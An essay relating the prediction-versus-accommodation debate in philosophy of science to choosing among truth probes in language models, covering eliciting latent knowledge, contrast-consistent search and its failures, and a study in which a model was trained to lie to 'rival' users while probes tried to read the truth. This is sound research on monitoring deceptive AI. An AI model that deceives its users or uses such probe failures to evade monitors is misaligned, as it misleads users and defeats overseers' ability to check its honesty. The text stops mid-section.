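# Novel prediction, accommodated data and the choice among truth probes in language models

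## What are prediction, accommodation and a truth probe?

In the philosophy of science, predictivism is the view that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted it than when someone built the hypothesis to fit the evidence. The dispute goes back at least to the 1840s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, while John Stuart Mill thought such successes served mainly to impress the ignorant.

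The same disagreement now bears on a practical problem with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers can fit a simple classifier, called a truth probe, to a model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones. Several probes can do this equally well on known facts but give different answers to unsettled questions. Anyone choosing among them needs to know how much success on known facts counts in a probe's favor, and how much a correct answer to a new question would add.

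### Prediction and accommodation

Douglas and Magnus (2013) begin *State of the field* with three imaginary scientists. The first uses her theory to make a new prediction, tests it and is right. The second collects evidence and then alters her theory to fit it. The third gathers evidence in secret, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly "predicts" the result she already has. If the third scientist's deception was to claim more support for her theory than it has, then fitting a theory to evidence must support it less than predicting the evidence does, as predictivism holds. Someone who rejects predictivism has to reply that she lied about something with no bearing on whether her theory is true.

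In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. Dellsén prefers "fits" to "entails" because many hypotheses are statistical and give the data only some probability. "Fits" also suits truth probes, which are rarely right every time.

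From here on, this report uses slightly wider definitions. Accommodation means that a hypothesis fits data someone used to build or choose it. Prediction means that it fits data nobody used for either purpose, even if the data were already known. For example, a person who tries fifty ready-made hypotheses and keeps the one that fits the data has used the data to choose it, even though she built none of them.

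### Mercury and the two kinds of novelty

In everyday speech a prediction is about the future, and early writers on the subject used the word in a similar way. Karl Popper and, after him, Imre Lakatos counted evidence as novel only if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed. Such evidence is called temporally novel. Mercury's orbit poses a difficulty for this criterion, because astronomers knew about its anomalous precession decades before general relativity explained it, yet the precession is widely regarded as strong evidence for the theory.

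Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, moves forward a little with each revolution. The pull of the other planets explains more than 500 seconds of arc per century of this motion (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree), but leaves a small remainder unexplained. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846, found this discrepancy. Sheehan and Misch relate that he tried the same solution as before, proposing an unseen planet, or a ring of debris, inside Mercury's orbit. Observers looked for the planet, called Vulcan, but never found it. On 18 November 1915, Albert Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that the general theory of relativity gave an extra 43 seconds per century, compared with an observed gap of 45 ± 5.

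Astronomers had known of the gap for decades, so it was not temporally novel, yet physicists took it as strong support for the theory. The usual explanation is that Einstein had not used it to build the theory. Data are use-novel if they played no part in building the hypothesis, and most philosophers now use this criterion to separate prediction from accommodation. Dellsén's reason is that prediction keeps whatever value it has even when the data were already available, provided that they had no influence on the theory.

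Einstein's formula for the advance per orbit makes the point concrete:

ε = 24π³a² / (T²c²(1 − e²))

Here a is half the long axis of the orbit, T the orbital period, c the speed of light and e the eccentricity, which measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle. Every quantity on the right is obtained independently of the anomaly, and the formula has no adjustable parameter that Einstein could have tuned to get 43.

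The history is more complicated than the textbook example. According to Weinstein's *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), Einstein hoped to explain Mercury's motion as early as 1907, so the anomaly was one of the problems he wanted to solve, even if he didn't use it to derive the equations. According to Janssen and Renn's *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021), Einstein and his close friend Michele Besso worked out in 1913 what an earlier draft of the theory implied for Mercury and got only 18 seconds. Einstein kept quiet about the failure and carried on with the draft. He later dropped it, and in a November 1915 letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld he listed the 18 seconds among his reasons.

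On the definition above, that looks like some use of the data in choosing a theory. It was probably a small one, since Einstein had carried on for two years despite the bad number. Historians and philosophers disagree about the case, and Douglas and Magnus cite Elie Zahar on one side and John Earman and Clark Glymour on the other. Mercury is still a good illustration of what use-novelty means, though it is doubtful as a pure example. It also shows that use-novelty is harder to establish than temporal novelty, because it requires knowing what went into the theory and not just the dates.

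### Strong and weak predictivism

Predictivists disagree about why prediction should count for more than accommodation. Strong predictivism is the view that prediction is better support in itself. Even if everything else is equal, the same data support the same hypothesis more if nobody used them to make it. Weak predictivism is the view that successful prediction is a sign of something else that supports the hypothesis. Patrick Maher, for example, thinks it is a sign of a reliable method of finding hypotheses. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, think it is a sign that the hypothesis avoids overfitting, which is fitting the accidents of a sample so closely that the fit does not carry over to new data.

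Dellsén's main complaint against strong predictivism is that it gives a mysterious importance to how a hypothesis originated. Standard theories of justification appeal to perception or to how well beliefs fit together, not to where an idea came from. Weak predictivism avoids the mystery because it treats a hypothesis's origin only as a clue.

Successful predictions can be redundant as clues, though, when we have more direct information about a hypothesis. If we already know that a random process produced it, its successful predictions are not evidence that a reliable method did. If we can directly inspect the virtue that prediction is meant to indicate, learning that the hypothesis predicted its data adds nothing. This second case is a real possibility for truth probes, since anyone with the training code and data can examine how a probe was produced in far more detail than a historian can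 examine how Einstein reached his theories.

### How a linear truth probe works

A language model breaks text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, and these numbers are its activations. A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train on the activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a fairly standard recipe:

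1. Gather statements with known labels. One of their sets has 1,594 sentences on the pattern "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
2. Feed each statement to the model and record the activation at one layer, at the final token, which here is the full stop. By that point the model has had the chance to gather information from the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model with 32 layers, the record is a vector of 4,096 numbers.
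3. Subtract the average over all the training statements. Call the result h.
4. Fit a vector w, also 4,096 numbers long, so that the score σ(w·h) comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
5. Try the finished probe on statements kept back from the fitting, in this case 478 of the 1,594.

The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts that sum to a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. Geometrically, w is an arrow, known as the truth direction, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score depends only on how far along that arrow a statement's activation lies.

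Researchers have other ways of finding w. The simplest is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared this method with three others and found it reasonably accurate, though slightly less so than logistic regression (the method in the recipe above) and a linear support vector machine, another standard classifier. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. More than one direction can work, since *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) fitted a second probe at right angles to the first and it still beat chance.

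Poulis and colleagues measure how well a probe works using the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly picked true statement above a randomly picked false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every answer is reversed. They trained probes on plain statements about cities and applied them to negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In some early layers the AUROC fell to about 0, which means the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly but labelled them the wrong way round.

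*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way a model could come to have a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, a model can better predict what comes next by registering which kind of text it is processing. The researchers trained a one-layer toy model on data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a line.

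There is also good evidence that probes pick up more than wording. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported truth directions that carried over from one set of statements to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how much of this transfer a classifier could achieve from the wording alone, with no access to the model. The classifier was trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Its accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for the published probes on the same transfer.

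So the probes draw on something the model has learned about the world, but that something may not be truth. A probe that tracked what experts believe would pass this test just as well, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their own probes may track features that merely correlate with the truth label. In this report, a truth-like feature is anything a model represents that behaves much like truth on familiar statements.

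### Three candidates

Suppose that a team has fitted three probes to one language model, using 200 claims already known to be true or false. Candidate A tracks what is true, as far as the model's knowledge allows, candidate B tracks what informed people would say, and candidate C tracks what reads as plausible. Each labels 190 of the 200 claims correctly. This can easily happen because these three things are mostly the same on well-known matters, but they differ on questions that are still open. The examples below are invented.

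| Statement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | true | true |
| A drug that most specialists expect to succeed will fail its final trial. | true | false | false |
| A strange-sounding result that most specialists accept will hold up when repeated. | true | true | false |

Each row gives the label that a candidate assigns, which may be wrong. Because there are only two labels, one question cannot distinguish all three candidates, so the team needs at least two questions. The team sees only three lists of 4,096 numbers and the scores they produce, without the descriptions "what is true" or "what informed people would say". It has to work out from the numbers and scores which list, if any, is A.

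### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The obvious advice to the team is to wait until some open questions resolve and then keep the candidate that got them right. That advice runs together two questions, and the sections that follow answer both:

- Which data can separate candidates that agree so far?
- Does the same datum support the same hypothesis more for having been predicted?

Separation does not inherently depend on time. If the drug fails its trial, the result favours A over B because A labelled the statement true and B labelled it false. Mill could have accepted this without changing his position. The philosopher Alan Musgrave proposed defining novelty this way, so that a fact is novel for a theory if the best rival theory does not also yield it. On that definition, Mercury's motion is novel for general relativity because Newton's mechanics does not yield it. Syrjänen (2022),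 in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, reports the philosopher Eric Barnes's objection that if this only means a theory gets credit over its rivals for explaining what they cannot, predictivism becomes trivially true, since theories with more evidence are better supported than theories with less.

An old fact can still separate the candidates. For example, the team can tell A from B now by using a finding from last year that most informed people have not caught up with, as long as it was not among the 200. Some new facts won't help, because all three candidates will get them right, such as the fact that Paris will still be in France next year.

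The question about prediction can be isolated by comparing two cases in which the probe and the fact are the same and only the history differs. In the first, the team fits candidate A, and the drug trial reports its failure a month later. In the second, the trial has already reported, the team includes the result in the fitting data, and the procedure happens to return exactly the same vector w. All 4,096 of the probe's numbers are the same in both cases, and so is its score for the statement about the drug. A strong predictivist holds that the trial result supports "this probe tracks truth" more in the first case, where it came after the fitting. A weak predictivist agrees only if the difference in history is evidence of something else, such as how prone the fitting procedure is to overfitting. Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", would have said that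 the result gives equal support in both cases.

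## Why can several probes fit the same known facts equally well?

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. Some sequences end with a thief swapping the diamond for a fake, or tampering with the camera, while the footage looks normal. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, but that information is difficult to extract.

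An obvious method is to train a second component, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal computation and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply the right answers for training only in simple cases, where they are sure what happened. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly in cases too complicated for them to judge.

Two different reporters would do equally well on the simple cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the situation into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so the training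 data cannot distinguish them. They differ when a person would be fooled, and people cannot reliably label those cases.

When the people writing the labels make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces those mistakes. Suppose the team with three candidates took the labels for its 200 claims from informed people, who were wrong about four of them. A flawless probe for truth would match 196 labels, and a flawless probe for informed opinion would match all 200.

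### Aliasing and overfitting

Two features are aliased when they give the same label to every example in the fitting data. Aliasing is easy to mistake for overfitting because both produce probes that do well on known facts and fail later. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies probes fitted without any penalty on large weights, which tend to rely on directions that reflect only noise. One sign of such a direction is that it does not replicate on a separate sample of prompts, so held-out data can reveal this kind of overfitting. Aliased features still agree on held-out data from the same source, so that data cannot reveal aliasing.

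Extra data may do little to help choose between two probes. If candidates A and B disagree on a fraction d of the claims that a source supplies, then n claims will include about nd on which they differ. If d is one in a thousand, 200 claims have an 82% chance of including none, and 5,000 claims will include about five. If d is zero, no number of claims will distinguish the probes. And if informed people wrote the labels, every claim on which the probes differ will favour B, the probe for informed opinion.

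Near-aliasing occurs in real data. In one set of statements about Spanish–English translation, *The Geometry of Truth* found a correlation of 0.95 between whether a statement is true and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. On those statements, a truth probe would be hard to distinguish from a probe for likely text, which is roughly candidate C. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues suggests a rival closer to B. In its training data, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears most often with it. A direction that a model learns from such data measures agreement with the majority of its training text, which is usually right about familiar facts.

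Probes for other properties have the same problem. *Latent Undertow* (2026) fitted probes for the intent of a text on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, repeating this so that each dataset was the test set once. The best kind of probe averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on the held-out dataset, compared with 0.998 on data like those it was fitted to. The paper argues that the probes pick up a mixture of intent and surface features peculiar to each dataset, because the two occur together in the fitting data, and that "probes overfit" is too general a diagnosis.

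### Underspecification, the general result

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had already described the general phenomenon in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The choice among them may then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

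Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow roughly as e^((β − 1/D)t), so early case counts can be used to estimate only the difference β − 1/D. The values β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 3% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 40% in the second. More precise early counts would not help distinguish them, but medical evidence on how long patients stay infectious would, because it helps estimate D independently of β.

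A second example uses real data and looks more like the choice among probes. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from genetic data. Many genetic variants occur in clusters whose members nearly always appear together, so each predictor used a different selection of one variant per cluster. All 1,000 did about equally well on British people like those in the fitting data, but their performance varied widely on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so scores on the British test set would have given almost no indication of which predictor would transfer.

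D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such ties from cases where the wrong feature fits better than the right one. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The team whose labels contain four errors has the same problem. This is worse than a tie, because choosing the probe that best fits the labels means rejecting the one that tracks truth.

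Language model researchers have since tried to choose among probes that fit equally well, either by using the logical properties of truth instead of labels or by adding labels of a different kind.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They thought few other features in a model would have this logical structure, so their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that does.

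It starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and turns each into a contrast pair: a text x⁺ that ends in "Yes" and a text x⁻ that ends in "No". The researchers record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, since otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word. Then they fit a linear probe p that minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

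[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving everything a score of 0.5, so the confidence term, min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}², penalises pairs in which neither score is near 0. The total loss is 0 + 0.25 for scores of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.01 + 0.04 for scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and zero for scores of 1 and 0. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and outputs yes if the result is above 0.5.

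CCS needs no labels because its loss doesn't depend on the right answers. For the same reason, a probe that scores true statements as true has the same loss as its mirror image, which scores them as false. In their tests, Burns and colleagues took whichever orientation was more accurate. This uses the labels, but only to choose between the two.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one option, and 83.7% for probes fitted with labels. In a more telling test, each prompt followed a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. So CCS can find something other than what the model is about to output.

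That something need not be knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of questions satisfies the CCS loss perfectly. Take a property h, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and let h equal 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then:

- the consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0;
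- the confidence term is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0.

The probe has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its answer to each question is h. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows how to convert any CCS probe into one with the same loss that gives any chosen set of answers. A probe that tracks informed opinion can also easily achieve a low loss, since people who answer yes to a question do not usually also answer no.

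The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with 100% accuracy.

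Researchers would remove such a crude pattern from real data, so another experiment used a character's opinions. In the prompt, Alice classifies texts by topic correctly, except that she mislabels texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. They did well on the thirteen other topics, so tests on topics such as animals or films would not have revealed the error.

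Even these experiments allow more than one explanation. In a version where each film review came with Alice's stated opinion, the probes appeared to track that opinion. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might only have detected whether two words in the prompt, each "positive" or "negative", matched, which would produce the same results.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) responded to this work with a method intended to remove distracting features before the CCS search begins. The method could remove a feature that tracks a stray word. Farquhar and colleagues expect features that represent the beliefs of simulated characters to be harder to remove, because a feature that represents someone's beliefs will tend to satisfy any consistency property that knowledge satisfies.

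### How many truth-like features are there?

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, had foreseen that the search might return "what a human would say". Burns argued in 2022 that this would be manageable if three hypotheses held for a highly capable model:

- The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it are both useful for predicting text, but whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it seldom is.
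- Researchers can list these features, for example by repeating the search and each time requiring a feature uncorrelated with those already found.
- One feature on the list is whether the statement is actually true, as far as the model can tell.

The next step would be to pick the right feature from the list. One bit of information halves a list, so n bits are enough for 2ⁿ candidates. Burns usually imagined needing 1 to 3 bits (two to eight candidates) and thought that even 10 bits (1,024 candidates) would not be very different. The team's three candidates need about 1.6 bits. Burns also proposed ways to determine the remaining bits, which a later section covers.

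Farquhar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that there are only a few features a truth probe could be detecting. Language models can represent many features, and representing what is true according to different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps them predict internet text. Each of these would be another candidate for what the probe detects.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tried to count the probes that fit. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, making each new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there were 20. Accuracy declined only slightly, and on one model it went from 92% for the first direction to 91% for the second. Combinations of these directions often worked well too. If each of the 20 can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and choosing among them takes at least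 20 bits.

Burns replied that what matters is how many of the directions are functionally different. If all 20 sort statements into the same two groups, they are one candidate for practical purposes. This is a fair objection to counting directions, but Roger's accuracy figures cannot show whether the 20 are functionally different, because they come from questions with known answers, where aliased features give the same classifications. Roger also found that accuracy drops to chance after the removal of a single direction, the difference between the average true and the average false activation. This does not establish that there is a single underlying feature, because removing that direction makes the two averages equal in every direction, which would remove the average difference from any number of truth-like features at once. Finding out how many distinct candidates there are would require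 comparing the directions' classifications on questions where they might differ.

A yes-or-no question that splits the remaining candidates evenly supplies one bit. Twenty well-chosen questions could therefore in principle supply the 20 bits needed to pick one candidate out of a million, although knowing the right answers is the harder part.

### A case of perfect aliasing

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game in which the rival features are known exactly. The prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the code that links letters to values changes on every trial. With a code in which K means 1 and L means 0, the labels are:

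| | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

The changing code prevents a probe from passing as a truth probe just by detecting which letter comes next. But on ally trials the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Fitting a probe for truth on these trials therefore uses the same labels as fitting one for the prescribed answer, and produces the same probe. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

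Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. A probe fitted on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs at the model's final layer. It ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. Someone who took it for a truth probe might well have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

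To fix this, Jayabahu fitted probes on ally and rival trials together, all labelled with the secret bit. These probes scored 1.000 on the same held-out rival trials in all three runs, so a linear probe could still find the truth. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the mixed set was also about twice as large (700 examples against roughly 350) and Jayabahu did not test sets of equal size.

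When features are aliased, a probe may follow any of them, and sometimes it follows truth. In two other models in the study, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes fitted on ally trials alone had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Even in the models where such probes were reversed at the final layer, they read the bit correctly at earlier layers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) had similarly found that middle-layer probes fitted in contexts where a model answers truthfully usually still track what it knows in contexts where it answers untruthfully.

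Another of Jayabahu's experiments is the closest match to the team's situation. It used Llama-3.1-8B with instructions to deceive rivals and no reward training. Jayabahu fitted one probe under a reference prompt and another under a differently worded prompt, then tested both under the second wording. Both probes were right on every held-out ally trial, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. Testing on more ally trials of this kind would not have shown which probe to keep.

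Mixed fitting ruled out the prescribed answer as an alternative to truth, but it did not rule out every other alternative. Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probes may be reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version where the model has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. There, the mixed-fitted probe was at chance until after layer 16 and later reached 1.000. This counts against simple copying, but no model in that version deceived rivals reliably. Probes also transferred poorly between the two versions. One model's mixed-fitted probe from the stated-bit game fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit.

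The repair also needs labelled rival trials, meaning cases where the model ought to answer falsely and the researcher knows the truth. Anyone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving may have none, and Jayabahu offers no way to identify a truth probe without them. For the team choosing between A and B, the equivalent is a claim that informed people get wrong but the team knows how to answer correctly. Such claims are scarce because informed people tend to change their minds soon after the answer comes out.

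## Can data used to build a hypothesis also support it?

The strongest claim against accommodation is the null support thesis, which is that a hypothesis gets no support from data it was built to fit. If the thesis were true, the 200 known claims would be no evidence for candidates A, B or C, however well the probes matched them.

### Giere's argument and Howson's urn

The argument philosophers know best for the view that data used to build a hypothesis cannot also support it comes from Ronald Giere. His *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses* defines a good test as a procedure that is unlikely to make us accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one. His example is Augustin Fresnel, a French physicist who won an Academy of Sciences prize with a wave model of diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles. Fresnel knew what pattern of light and dark bands a straight edge produces, and he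 refused to consider any model that gave a different pattern. Any model he put forward was therefore almost certain to fit, whether or not it was right about diffraction in general. In a 1984 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Giere wrote that facts used in this way "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

Giere allowed that the straight-edge pattern could count as a test if we knew how likely Fresnel was to arrive at a correct model when the model had to fit that pattern. But Giere thought this probability was unknown at best, and probably fairly low, since even experienced scientists often come up with bad models.

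Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its outcome. A finished hypothesis has fixed content, and the experiment could have had an outcome that contradicted it. This reply is weaker than it seems because Giere's complaint is about the procedure for building the hypothesis. If the experiment had turned out differently, the scientist would have built a different hypothesis to fit it.

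Howson's counterexample is harder to answer. An urn holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ticket, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats this many times, then hypothesises that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. Suppose that 620 of 1,000 draws are black. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000), or about 0.015, so a reasonable hypothesis is that between 59% and 65% of the tickets in the urn are black. That estimate comes entirely from the draws, which are also very good evidence for it.

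One such example is enough to refute the null support thesis, which allows no exceptions. According to Douglas and Magnus, predictivists now largely accept that accommodated data give some support, and argue only that predictions give more or better support.

### Two meanings of "no matter what"

The urn shows that Giere's argument goes wrong somewhere, but not where. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, traces the error to an ambiguity. Giere's argument depends on the idea that when someone builds a hypothesis to fit the data, a good fit is certain no matter what. This could mean either of two things:

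- A good fit is certain whatever the data are.
- A good fit is certain whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Building a hypothesis to fit the data guarantees only that some hypothesis will fit, whatever the data are. The data still support the hypothesis unless a false one would have fitted just as easily.

Mayo's simplest example is the average score of her logic class on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. She adds up the scores, divides by the number of students and gets 1121, so she hypothesises that the class average is 1121. Her method would have produced a hypothesis that fitted the scores whatever they were, but barring mistakes in arithmetic, that hypothesis could not have been false. It would therefore be absurd to ask for a new prediction before believing the result.

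Few scientific hypotheses follow from the data as directly as that, so Mayo adds the example of an opinion poll, which works like Howson's urn. If 45% of a random sample approve of the president, the pollster infers that between 42% and 48% of the population do. The interval always fits the sample, but a method with 95% reliability produces a false interval only one time in 20. Mayo compares this with a "wishful thinking" pollster who concludes that at least half the population approves, whatever the sample shows. That procedure is bad because it would reach this conclusion even if it were false.

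The distinction also explains some everyday judgments. Within a day of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility. They called after the first news reports, and people gave their claims little credence. Within a week, investigators had traced an identification number on a piece of the bombers' van to the man who rented it. The callers and the investigators all built their stories from facts already known. But an innocent person could easily have made a call, while the number would have been very unlikely to lead to a man who had nothing to do with the van.

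### Severe tests and hunting for correlations

Mayo's positive proposal is that data support a hypothesis when the hypothesis has passed a severe test. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, gives two conditions for this:

1. The data fit the hypothesis.
2. If the hypothesis were false, the test would very probably have produced a worse fit, or none.

Accommodation often fails the second condition. Suppose researchers compare adolescents who were breast-fed as infants with others who were bottle-fed. They look at twenty factors, such as high blood pressure, diabetes and psychological problems. For each factor, chance alone has a 5% probability of producing a difference large enough to impress them. They find one such difference, in psychological problems, and report it without mentioning the other nineteen comparisons.

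If none of the twenty differences is real and the factors are independent, the probability of finding at least one that looks real is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The researchers were therefore more likely than not to have something to report even if breast-feeding made no difference to any of the factors. If they had planned in advance to examine only psychological problems, that probability would have been 5%. Choosing the best of many candidate probes on the same data raises a similar problem.

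Hitchcock and Sober objected in 2004 that Mayo uses two notions of severity, one for cases she approves of and another for cases she doesn't. In their example, Marsha lays a tape measure along her desk, reads 150 and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She measures very carefully, so her measurement is good evidence. Hitchcock and Sober offer two interpretations of "if the hypothesis were false, a fit this good would be unlikely". The "rigid" interpretation concerns only the hypothesis that Marsha or the researchers ended up with, while the "non-rigid" one concerns whatever hypothesis they would have ended up with. The table compares these with the question that Mayo says we should ask.

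| | Marsha's desk | Twenty factors |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid: how likely is so good a fit with this particular hypothesis, if it is false? | very unlikely | 5% |
| Non-rigid: how likely is so good a fit with whatever hypothesis comes out? | almost certain | at least 64% |
| Mayo: how likely is the procedure to put out a false hypothesis? | very unlikely | 64% if no difference is real |

Both procedures are acceptable under the rigid reading and unacceptable under the non-rigid one, but Mayo's question distinguishes between the two procedures. She says that her criterion stays the same throughout, but that applying it requires looking at the rule used to arrive at the hypothesis, including the other hypotheses that the rule might have produced.

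This answers the objection as far as the verdicts go, but part of the difficulty remains. In the desk example, "false" means that this particular measurement is wrong. In the other example, the 64% figure is based on the assumption that all twenty differences are due to chance, which is much stronger than assuming that the reported difference is. If some of the others were real, the most impressive difference would more often be one of those, and the error rate would be lower. We also have to decide what rule the researchers were following, since those who looked at twenty factors may have been prepared to look at forty. Mayo accepts that severity can't always be calculated and puts the burden on the tester to show that the hypothesis has been well tested.

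### Worrall on free parameters

Some procedures protect a general claim by adjusting the details around it. Mayo describes a psychic who claims to see drawings inside sealed envelopes. When he fails, he adds that his powers don't work while sceptical scientists are watching. The amended claim fits this failure, but he can find an excuse for any failure, so he will never conclude that he has no powers.

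Explaining away a bad result is sometimes legitimate. British expeditions photographed stars near the sun during the 1919 eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight. Two sets of results supported the prediction and a third seemed to contradict it. Astronomers discarded the third because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers the mirror explanation a hypothesis that was built to fit the data but still passed a severe test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Hudson questions this history, arguing that there were legitimate reasons to think the third result might be reliable. Mayo replies that the result was suspect enough to justify discarding it.

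John Worrall explains what support is missing when the data could not have counted against a general claim. He treats a theory as a core claim plus more specific claims that set its free parameters, the quantities that the core leaves open. When scientists use data to set a parameter, the data support the resulting specific version of the theory only if the core has independent support. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. The same data typically give the core no support.

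His standard example is the wave theory of light. The core says that light is a periodic disturbance in some medium, but it doesn't say what the wavelength of any particular colour is. To find the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, shine it through two narrow slits onto a screen, where it forms alternating bright and dark fringes. In the standard approximation, the distance between neighbouring bright fringes is

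s = λD/d

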